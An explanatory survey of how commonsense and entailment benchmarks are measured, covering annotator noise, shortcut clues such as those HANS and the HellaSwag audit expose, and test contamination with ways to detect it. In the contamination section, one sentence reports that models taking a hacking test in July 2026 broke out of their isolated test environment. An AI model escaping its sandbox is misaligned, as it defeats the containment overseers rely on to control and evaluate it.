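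Level noise was small. In the true-or-false format it ranged from 0.02 to 0.05, so the annotators accepted similar shares of the statements. Pattern noise was between 0.22 and 0.23 in the same format. Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that pattern noise makes up most of the total, but their figures don't quite support this. They split the square of the total noise into level noise squared, pattern noise squared and a remainder. For the true-or-false items about a holiday abroad, the remainder (0.063) is larger than pattern noise squared (0.052).

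A simpler measure is how often two people disagree. The published figures imply that two randomly chosen laboratory annotators would disagree on roughly 15% to 19% of the items, and two of the online workers on about 18% of the sentences. These rates are high for questions about everyday objects such as tents and toothbrushes. Careless workers don't seem to be the main cause, because the six laboratory annotators disagreed about as often, and leaving out workers who had labelled few sentences barely changed the pattern noise.

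The change of format probably explains some of the disagreement on ComVE. The original test presents two similar sentences, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", and the solver picks the more plausible one. Kejriwal and colleagues showed workers one sentence at a time. Some workers accepted "A dog plays volleyball", which is hard to judge on its own but might be easy to judge next to a sentence about a person playing volleyball.

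To see how noise affects human scores, Kejriwal and colleagues scored each annotator in turn as if they were the system being tested, using the other annotators' most common answer as the key. The laboratory annotators mostly scored above 85%, with a margin of error of 3 to 5 points. These margins mostly reflect the length of the test, though the researchers take them as a sign of what noise can do to a comparison. A score of 90% on 300 items has a margin of about 3.4 points even when the key is flawless.

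The ChatGPT results are better evidence. They come from testing the model on 100 sentences on which all five workers agreed, 100 on which one worker disagreed and 100 on which two did.

| Workers' agreement | Share of the 2,000 sentences | ChatGPT, workers' majority as key | ChatGPT, published key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 62% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 to 1 | 25% | 90% | 86% |
| 3 to 2 | 13% | 70% | 76% |

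On the most disputed sentences, ChatGPT's answers scored 70% or 76%, depending on the answer key. Over the whole test, the differences between the keys nearly cancel out, and ChatGPT would score between 90% and 91% with either one. Restricting the test to sentences with unanimous labels has a larger effect, raising the score to 95%. By the workers' key, about two thirds of ChatGPT's apparent mistakes would be on sentences that the workers disagreed about.

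These scores are out of date, since they come from an early version of ChatGPT. The problem with the answer key has grown since then, because as models improve, disputed items account for a larger share of their remaining "errors". A significance test doesn't help, since it assumes the key is correct. Kejriwal and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders publish every annotator's labels so that others can recompute the scores with a different key.

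### Common sense as agreement between people

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) uses no answer key. It argues that common sense really does differ between people, so a model should be compared with a population.

They used 4,407 short statements from news, campaign emails, books of aphorisms, AI datasets and online volunteers. Each of 2,046 people, mostly Americans recruited online, saw 50 statements and answered two questions about each: whether they agreed with it, and whether they thought most other people would. Each statement had 23 raters on average. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting asked 35 models the same two questions.

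A model's consensus score is the share of statements on which it sides with the human majority. Its awareness score is the share on which it correctly predicts that majority. The overall score, "commonsensicality", is the geometric mean of the two:

$$\text{commonsensicality} = \sqrt{\text{consensus} \times \text{awareness}}$$

People are scored the same way, so each model can be ranked among them. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best was Mixtral-8x22B, a freely downloadable French model, which scored 82.3% and ranked above 64.5% of the people. GPT-4 scored 80.6%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ranked above only about a third of the people. Within a family of models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 8.6 points. There was no clear link between commonsensicality and users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons of models.

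They also used each model to simulate a population, treating a 90% probability of "yes" as 90% of people saying yes. They then scored every statement by how widely the group agreed on it and how well its members predicted that agreement. The correlation between the simulated and human scores was at most 0.43, and only 0.13 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. Each half had only about a dozen raters per statement, so the 0.60 understates how stable people's views are. One likely cause of the models' low correlations is that many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, while people were divided.

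A low score on this test is weak evidence of poor understanding. Raters classed 2,805 of the statements, nearly two thirds, as opinions. One is "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which 12 of 21 people agreed with. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with it but correctly predicted that most people would agree. It lost consensus credit because its own answer differed from the majority's, though it had understood the saying and its audience well enough. The 12-to-9 majority could also easily have gone the other way with different respondents.

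The study is stronger as a criticism of human baselines. If people vary this much, a single human score hides the range that a model should be compared with. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, although the list includes GPT-5, so the rankings are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily score higher, because it could reason better than any of the participants and still disagree with most of them about success.

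### Do high scores show common sense?

In *Can AI have common sense?* (*Nature*, 2024), Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues doubt that existing tests can settle this question and call for new benchmarks of what reasoning consists of. One reason, from their noise audit, is that researchers disagree about how to measure common sense fully and reliably.

Other sceptics object to the names of the tests. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, by Ananya, reports computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability. Yanai Elazar of the Allen Institute for AI gives WinoGrande and HellaSwag as examples. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick a likely ending. Both may require common sense, but common sense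 also covers social situations, comparing quantities and much else. Similarly, *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) disputes that rising benchmark scores show rising general ability.

Progress since then has weakened parts of this case. Ananya describes models from 2024 or earlier that often failed questions about AI-generated text and got hardly any four- and five-digit multiplications right. The best current models write large programs and produce new mathematical proofs, so it is no longer plausible that scores have risen without any gain in general ability. Mitchell's distinction still holds, because it concerns what can be inferred from a test. A WinoGrande score of 95% is as poor evidence of general common sense today as it was in 2022, and everything else the models can do is better evidence.

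Some people think that behaviour is the only possible evidence of understanding. On this view, understanding something means being able to answer questions about it, explain it, apply it to new cases and notice when it doesn't fit. A system that does this across many tasks understands, whatever goes on inside it. We judge other people's understanding in much the same way. A discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) quotes a related definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks. One reader replied that this definition is open to the same obvious objection as the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. The objection is usually that the right behaviour can come from the wrong process.

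A lookup table with every answer to a fixed test would get full marks and understand nothing. It would fail on the first new question, so people who equate understanding with performance can deny that it understands without looking inside. But that defence requires varied and unfamiliar tasks, which a fixed benchmark in a single format doesn't provide. They should therefore agree with people who think the internal workings matter that a near-human score on WinoGrande is not enough to show understanding. The two sides disagree about whether a system that does well on everything anyone can think to try would understand. Current models are closer to that case than earlier ones, though they still make mistakes that a competent person would not.

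Tedeschi and colleagues also suggest that a system should be able to explain its answers before anyone calls it superhuman. In 2023 they described this as very hard for models. Current models explain their answers fluently, but part of the original objection still applies, because an explanation can be convincing without describing how the model reached the answer.

### Old failures and current models

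In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Bowman, one of the researchers behind SNLI and MultiNLI, warns that language researchers also often make models sound less capable than they are. His main example is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added misleading sentences to SQuAD passages. The best system they tested, ReasoNet, fell from an F1 score of 81 to 39 on the harder of two versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same version. Yet papers published in 2020 still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

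Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. Someone who reads only such papers can badly underestimate what language models can do. On SuperGLUE's Winograd task, with only a few training examples, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while the newer DeBERTa reached 96%.

Bowman also criticizes how researchers use a 2020 argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects language to something outside it. He accepts this for some definitions of meaning. But by those definitions, a program that learned only from text would have no access to meaning even if it translated perfectly and had a detailed internal model of the world. The argument therefore gives no basis for predicting how well a model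 will do on a language task, although other papers cite it as if it did. It is also less relevant now that the leading models learn from images and from feedback on their answers as well as from text.

Bowman's warning has become more important as progress has sped up. A lag of two or three years between a model's release and the published analysis of its flaws now spans several generations of models. The warning applies to the ChatGPT figures in the noise audit and to most of the rankings by Nguyen and colleagues. But an older model's failure on a test doesn't show that current models would pass it. Some weaknesses disappear with the next model and others persist, and the only way to tell which is to run the old test on the new model.

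Bowman is equally critical of hype, and he thinks understating what models can do makes real harms harder to prevent. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who insist that the system understands nothing. It may then ignore the same researchers when they warn, correctly, that the system is biased against some of the people it judges.

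## How can a model score well without doing the intended task?

A shortcut is a pattern in the test items that lets a model get the right answer without the intended reasoning. For example, if most hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions, a model can get most of those items right without comparing the hypothesis with the premise. Shortcuts are one reason a near-human score can overstate what a model understands.

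### How item writers leave clues

SNLI's workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption, and many of them fell into habits that saved time. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed sentence replaces the details with a vague count, "at least three people". The neutral one adds a motive, that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family. The contradiction uses "not" to deny that she is taking money for any of her sticks.

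Habits like these tie particular words to particular answers. Denying something is the easiest way to contradict it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which rules out almost anything else a person in a photograph might be doing, and "cat", probably because so many photographs showed dogs. Length is also a clue, because writers of neutral hypotheses usually add information. About half of SNLI's hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral.

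Some of these clues may have come from the instructions. Their worked example described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of entailment in the finished corpus.

Each clue appears in few items. In SNLI, none of the five words most closely tied to contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. A model has to learn many such clues to raise its score much, but half a million training examples give it plenty of chances to learn them.

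### Hiding part of the question

A partial-input test measures how well a model can score using clues alone. Researchers train a model on only part of each item, such as the hypothesis without the premise, and then test it on the same part of new items. It's impossible to work out whether a hypothesis contradicts a premise without seeing the premise, so if there are no clues, the model should do no better than always picking the most common answer.

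Gururangan and colleagues ran this test with a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network that takes the whole hypothesis as input. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Most common answer | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
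|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Some of the classifier's answers would be right by luck, so its score of 67% overstates the share of SNLI items it could solve. If it could solve a share k of the items and picked one of the three labels at random for the rest, its expected score would be k + (1 − k)/3. This gives a k of about one half for SNLI and about 0.3 for MultiNLI.

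Poliak and colleagues tested a model on ten entailment datasets, giving it only the hypothesis and not the premise. On six of them, it clearly did better than always guessing the most common answer. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result at the time (80.6%).

Gururangan and colleagues tested how much ordinary entailment models depended on the clues by dividing the test items into "easy" ones, which their classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues, but a model that used only those clues would have got nearly all the hard items wrong, so this one must also have used the premise. Some of the gap may also come from items that are hard for other reasons, such as a disputed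 label.

### Tests on which the shortcut fails

A better way to find out whether a model uses a shortcut is to give it items on which the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this with HANS, a set of 30,000 entailment items. They suspected that models followed three rules of thumb about words that the two sentences share:

| Rule: the premise entails... | Example where the rule fails | BERT where the rule works | BERT where it fails |
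|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete phrase or clause within it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

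McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%. HANS has only two answers, entailed or not, so guessing would score 50%. BERT's scores of 4% and 16% are too far below that to come from guessing, and they are what a model would get if it nearly always followed the rules. Its average over all six groups was about 55%, which on its own would have looked like guessing.

The rules work well on MultiNLI, whose training split has 2,158 items that fit the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that break it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's score rose to 100% in every group. Since the same kind of model could learn the distinction, the original failure came largely from the training data.

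Some of the improvement was narrow, however. The passive sentence "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues left pairs like this out of the added training items but kept passive sentences that did not entail their hypotheses. BERT then got every pair of the omitted kind wrong, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment.

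People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Online workers scored 76%, and three people trained in linguistics scored 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed items (75% and 77%), so they were probably not following the three rules.

BERT still learns the lexical overlap shortcut with ordinary training. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 9.5% on items where the shortcut fails. A method that finds shortcuts and trains the model to depend on them less raised the score to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. The MultiNLI score barely changed, from 84.6% to 83.7%, so that score is almost no guide to whether a model uses this shortcut.

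*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports a more extreme case. Each item in the test has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are assumptions that could link the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the score of people without training. When BERT was given only the warrants, without the claim or reason, its best run still scored 71%.

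The strongest single clue Niven and Kao found was the word "not". Across the whole dataset, when only one warrant contained "not", that warrant was right 61% of the time. In the test split the figure was 52%, so relying on "not" alone would have scored less than two points above guessing, and BERT must have combined many clues.

To cancel out cues in the warrants, Niven and Kao added a mirrored copy of each item that reverses the claim and swaps the right and wrong warrants. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. A model that uses only the warrants picks the same one both times and is right exactly once. BERT's best run on this mirrored test scored 53%, and its average was 50%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. Their result concerns a 2018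 model with 1,210 training examples and is weak evidence about current models.

### Why a shortcut may go unused

Researchers often dismissed a model's score once a partial-input test had exposed clues to the answers in the data. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) object in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that a model trained on such data may still learn to do the task properly. It has to rely on the clues only when the rest of the input is hidden, as in a partial-input test.

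They tested this with SNLI items that a partial-input model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the answer changed, much as in a contrast set. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which she walks an ox through a green field. They rewrote the premise to put her on an ox in the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

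A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer as before. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, was clearly using the context. Given both sentences, it got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items right, and about 76% of another 300 items from a related task, where guessing would score 50%.

RoBERTa did not always use the context well. Its accuracy was at least 76% for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% when the answer changed from neutral to entailment. It had scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test, so the clues may still have misled it on some of the rewritten items. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but does not prove that it is. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that models trained on whole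 items can still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

A low score on partial input doesn't rule out shortcuts. The shortcuts that HANS tests for rely on comparing the words in the premise and hypothesis, so a test that hides the premise can't detect them.

### The HellaSwag audit

A model should need the start of a HellaSwag scene to choose its ending. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What the HellaSwag?* and also had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet look for faults in all 10,042 validation items. In one item, a man is sitting on a roof. The four endings have him wrapping a pair of skis, holding a Rubik's cube, ripping off tiles, or pulling up "roofing on a roof", which is the right answer. The skis and the Rubik's cube are absurd, but the other two endings are about equally good.

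| Fault found by Claude | Share of items |
|---|---|
| At least one nonsensical wrong ending | 84.5% |
| Ungrammatical prompt | 39.7% |
| At least one ungrammatical wrong ending | 39.4% |
| Another ending as good as the right one | 21.1% |
| Ungrammatical right ending | 6.1% |
| No plausible ending | 4.1% |
| Wrong ending marked as right | 3.7% |

In its first round of checks, Claude rated only 4.9% of HellaSwag items as free of problems. That rating is too harsh, because the benchmark's builders wanted wrong endings that people would find absurd. Chizhov and colleagues also cite Edwin Chen's earlier check of 300 items, which found errors in 36%. Both checks found enough problems to matter, and some of these can help a model. Wrong endings are ungrammatical more often than right ones, even after adjusting for there being three per item, so a model can gain by choosing the best-written ending.

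Chizhov and colleagues then removed the prompt and had ten models choose from the endings alone. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. When they replaced the prompt with "Lorem ipsum" filler text for the eight smaller models, 55% to 71% of the answers stayed the same, depending on the model.

These figures include wrong answers that stayed wrong, and a model can keep most of its answers without the prompt yet still be more accurate with it. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 kept 71% of its answers when researchers compared the probabilities of the endings. Removing the prompt lowered its accuracy by 22 points, from 84% to 62%, which was still 37 points above guessing.

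To make a better test, Chizhov and colleagues removed the items they considered faulty and called the rest GoldenSwag. They first removed six items with toxic content, 4,064 with nonsensical or ungrammatical prompts, and 1,975 more with ungrammatical wrong endings. They then removed items whose marked answer was faulty or disputed, items with several good endings or none, and 510 items whose endings differed too much in length. Finally, they removed 1,076 items that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the prompt. This left 1,525 items, 98.2% of them from WikiHow.

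Without the prompt, the smaller models scored below 25% on GoldenSwag, which is worse than guessing. But some drop was inevitable, because Chizhov and colleagues had used these same models to decide which items to remove.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right ending from the endings alone. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. GoldenSwag's filtering had removed items that untrained models could solve without the prompt, but it left many clues that a model could learn through training. One likely clue is the difference between human and machine writing, since a language model wrote all the wrong endings. These scores don't measure whether GoldenSwag predicts performance on other tasks better than HellaSwag does.

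### How far current models rely on shortcuts

Newer multiple-choice tests also contain clues to the right answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model that scored 39% on MMLU from the answer options alone, where guessing would score 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which may have added clues. Without special training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options, so the 41% is a better measure of the clues in the test than of how much a model would normally use them.

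Entailment items written by language models also contain clues to the answer. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) recreated part of SNLI with hypotheses written by GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B. BERT scored between 86% and 96% when given only these hypotheses, compared with 70% for Srikanth and Rudinger's RoBERTa when given only human-written ones. Writing patterns probably vary less among three models than among thousands of workers. According to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), the models used strategies similar to those of the workers.

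Stronger models can score well from the answer options alone, without special training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science where guessing would score about 25%.

Balepur and colleagues also read 180 pieces of reasoning that three of the models had written about ARC items. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

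Inferring a missing question from its answer options takes knowledge, so a high score from the options alone doesn't always mean that the test is bad or the model is weak. But Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen some of the test items in training. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer.

Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches the correct one. Using mathematics problems, they measured how well this method and multiple choice each agreed with an exact check of the answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Matching by a small model scored 0.97, and multiple choice scored 0.26. Matching only works when a question has a specific answer, so it would not suit HellaSwag, whose scenes could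 continue in many sensible ways.

The most recent evidence on entailment comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who removed all the nouns from test items. People find many of the resulting items difficult or impossible to answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remained:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{without nouns}} - c}{s_{\text{normal}} - c}$$

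Here s is the model's accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. RoBERTa, for instance, scored 87.8% on MultiNLI and had an R of 72, so it still scored about 72.5% without nouns.

Seven large language models that answered without reasoning first had an R of 36 to 70 on MultiNLI and 14 to 29 on ANLI, an entailment test whose writers tried to fool models. This gap alone is weak evidence of shortcuts, because ANLI's items may depend more on nouns.

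Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the models to have trained on it. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some with instructions to avoid the best-known clues. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items than on the others. When they instead removed function words (the small grammatical words that carry many of the clues), the advantage reversed. This is strong evidence that the models can exploit these clues, but it doesn't show how often they do so when they see the whole item.

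The eighth model, xAI's Grok 4.7, always reasons before it answers. Its R was 43 on MultiNLI and 38 on ANLI, a much smaller gap than for the others. Reasoning may make models less dependent on shortcuts, but this evidence comes from one model tested on 400 items per task. The researchers had switched reasoning off in the other hosted models and in the open models that offered it, so the results for those models may not apply when they reason.

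## How do test items leak into training, and how much do scores gain?

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants, in training data. A model trained on a test item may recall the answer instead of using the intended reasoning or a shortcut. This can raise its score without making it better at the task, and the gain depends on how the items entered the data and how often the model was trained on them.

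### Routes into the training data

The most obvious way test items leak into training is as verbatim copies, because benchmark builders usually publish their items and answers online and developers gather training text from the web in bulk. Deleting the original file is not enough to prevent this, because people soon copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and derived datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out.

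Test items also leak in reworded form. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists paraphrases, translations, blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups as examples. A forum thread explaining why one option is right can reveal the answer without quoting the whole question. Some developers also add test items to training data on purpose to raise their leaderboard rank.

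A model can also learn answers from the text that a test came from. For example, a model trained on a WikiHow article may pick the right ending for a HellaSwag item taken from it, even if HellaSwag itself was never in the training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, treat this as a separate kind of contamination because keeping a test private can't prevent it. They also count it as contamination when a model finds answers during the test, for instance by searching the web. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated test environment, though accounts differ on whether they reached the answers that way.

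Searching training data for copied test items finds almost none of the material written in the style of a test. *TinyGSM* (2023) used language models to generate 11 million questions in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. Only 22 of them shared a sequence of 13 words with GSM8K's test items, so a model trained on the rest still gets millions of practice questions.

Scores can rise even when no test text enters the training data. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, tests them all on the same 1,000 items, and keeps the best. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 91.8% on average, but the extra 1.8 points will vanish on a new test. Real versions share many mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) count such selection as a source of contamination,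 which they define as a score that doesn't carry over to similar tests.

### Looking for traces

The oldest check is to search the training data for word sequences from the test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-3 and compared each full score with the score on items that had no match. On a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the items had a possible match, but removing the matched items barely changed most scores. OpenAI marked the Physical IQA and Winograd results with an asterisk as possibly contaminated.

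Searching training data for text that matches test items can raise false alarms. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found significant overlap between a large collection of web text and BoolQ. But BoolQ gives the model the Wikipedia passage during the test anyway, and a match on the passage doesn't reveal the yes-or-no answer, as Chung and Kim point out in a later version of *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026). Word matching also misses reworded test items. In a 2023 experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, Yang and others trained a 13-billion-parameter model on such items, and its scores rose to GPT-4's level.

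Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they look for signs of leaked test items in the model's behaviour. Some benchmark builders put a unique marker string in their files, and a model that reproduces the string must have been trained on a file containing it. However, many copies of the items leave the string out, and older benchmarks often lack one.

Researchers can also give a model the first half of an item and ask for the rest. A word-for-word continuation suggests that the model memorized the text, although for HellaSwag it may have seen that text on WikiHow rather than in the benchmark. The test can also miss leaked items, because a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

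A related method checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the item's exact wording. One version looks only at the least probable words, since unseen text normally contains a few improbable ones. Plain, predictable sentences can be mistaken for training data because they get high probability even if the model never saw them. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can also hide signs of contamination, according to work cited by Xiao and Cheng (2026) in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*.

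Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of the items instead. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to find it more probable than any other. Suppose a researcher shuffles the items 99 times, and the published order turns out more probable than all 99 shuffles. Without contamination, the chance of that is 1 in 100. To make the test more sensitive, Oren and colleagues divide the file into segments and calculate for each one

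$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled order})$$

They then check whether the average of these differences is reliably above zero. To test the method, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text with planted test sets, including items from HellaSwag, Physical IQA and MultiNLI. They very clearly detected sets planted ten or more times and sometimes detected a set planted only twice. In four public models they found little evidence of contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports evidence of contamination in three other small models on several multilingual tests, including XCOPA, a version of the commonsense test COPA.

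The order test doesn't detect paraphrases, items scattered through the training data, or copies in a different order. It also requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. And if a file groups related items, such as several questions about one passage, a model may assign a higher probability to the published order even if it wasn't trained on the file.

### GSM1k, a newly written equivalent

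Comparing scores on a benchmark and a new test of equal difficulty shows how much the benchmark score depends on its particular items, however they leaked into training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a test for GSM8K, called GSM1k. People wrote all the problems without help from language models, after seeing three GSM8K examples with a similar number of solution steps. Other people then solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded any with conflicting answers. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after this check, a quality audit and a final selection to match the numerical size of GSM8K's answers.

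GSM8K and GSM1k seem about equally hard. When 19 people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K or 4.4 from GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues also found little difference for two older models whose training data predates GSM8K, but those models solve so few such problems that the comparison is weak.

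The worst models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. A score of 70% on GSM1k's 1,205 problems has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so a small gap for a single model may be chance. The results for the Phi and Mistral families are more convincing, because nearly all of their models did worse on the new problems. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that some had partly memorised it.

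The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of 2024 showed little or no gap. Their developers may have filtered their training data better, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that leaked answers no longer helped. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

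### Equivalents for commonsense and entailment

GSM1k tests arithmetic, and leaks may affect commonsense scores differently. In the nearest commonsense counterpart, Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write about 1,000 new items modelled on HellaSwag. The new items may be easier or harder than the originals, so the researchers used 20 other models to estimate which original score normally goes with a given score on the new items. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test and 72% on the original. A score of 60% on the new test normally goes with 37% on the original, so they estimate that contamination added 35 points.

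For entailment, the closest equivalent is the set of new items that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built from recent Wikipedia text. They did not match its difficulty to MultiNLI's, so the score gap between the two sets isn't comparable.

Xiao and Cheng reanalysed 47 public models' answers to original and paraphrased items from HellaSwag, GSM8K, MMLU and ARC. Paraphrasing lowered HellaSwag scores by about 21 points even for models without known contamination, so they subtracted the drop of a reference model, Llama 2, from each model's drop. The remaining drop was at most 3.5 points in 95% of cases, and the largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

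The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.997 between the two versions and no model moving more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises scores without reordering the leaderboard. Their claim about the order is well supported for these models, although a shift of three places can still change which one comes first. Their claim that contamination raises scores is not well supported, because the method subtracts any inflation that a model shares with Llama 2, which could be zero or large.

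### Planted leaks

Researchers can measure a leak's effect directly by causing it. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small four-option programming tasks with arbitrary right answers, so that a model could only guess or remember. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Scores were 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on tasks whose answers the version had seen, and the gain was nearly as large when Singh reworded the tasks. Even after 32 exposures to each record, the best score on seen tasks was only 35.7%. The result depends partly on how much weight Singh gave the extra training, so it can't be used as a general correction for benchmark scores.

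Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested whether training on leaked items also raises scores on other items from the same benchmark. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on half of the items in benchmarks of logic puzzles, murder mysteries and short programs. On some benchmarks, scores rose by about 20% on both the seen and unseen halves. With a more realistic mixture of leaked and clean material, the gain was around 15%. But the training examples included worked solutions from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may have taught Olmo how to solve that type of puzzle. The gains usually didn't extend to related benchmarks.

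*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that when much smaller models saw copies of a mathematics test early in training, their scores rose only because they memorised it. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* found that even 144 copies of a test item can lose their effect if the model then trains on enough other text, as many modern models do. The effect of a leak in the last stage of training has much less time to fade.

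### Practising the type of task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied models that may have been trained on a task without seeing the test itself. They compared 56 models that had not yet been fine-tuned. For the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained every model on the same examples, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or 600,000 mathematics problems.

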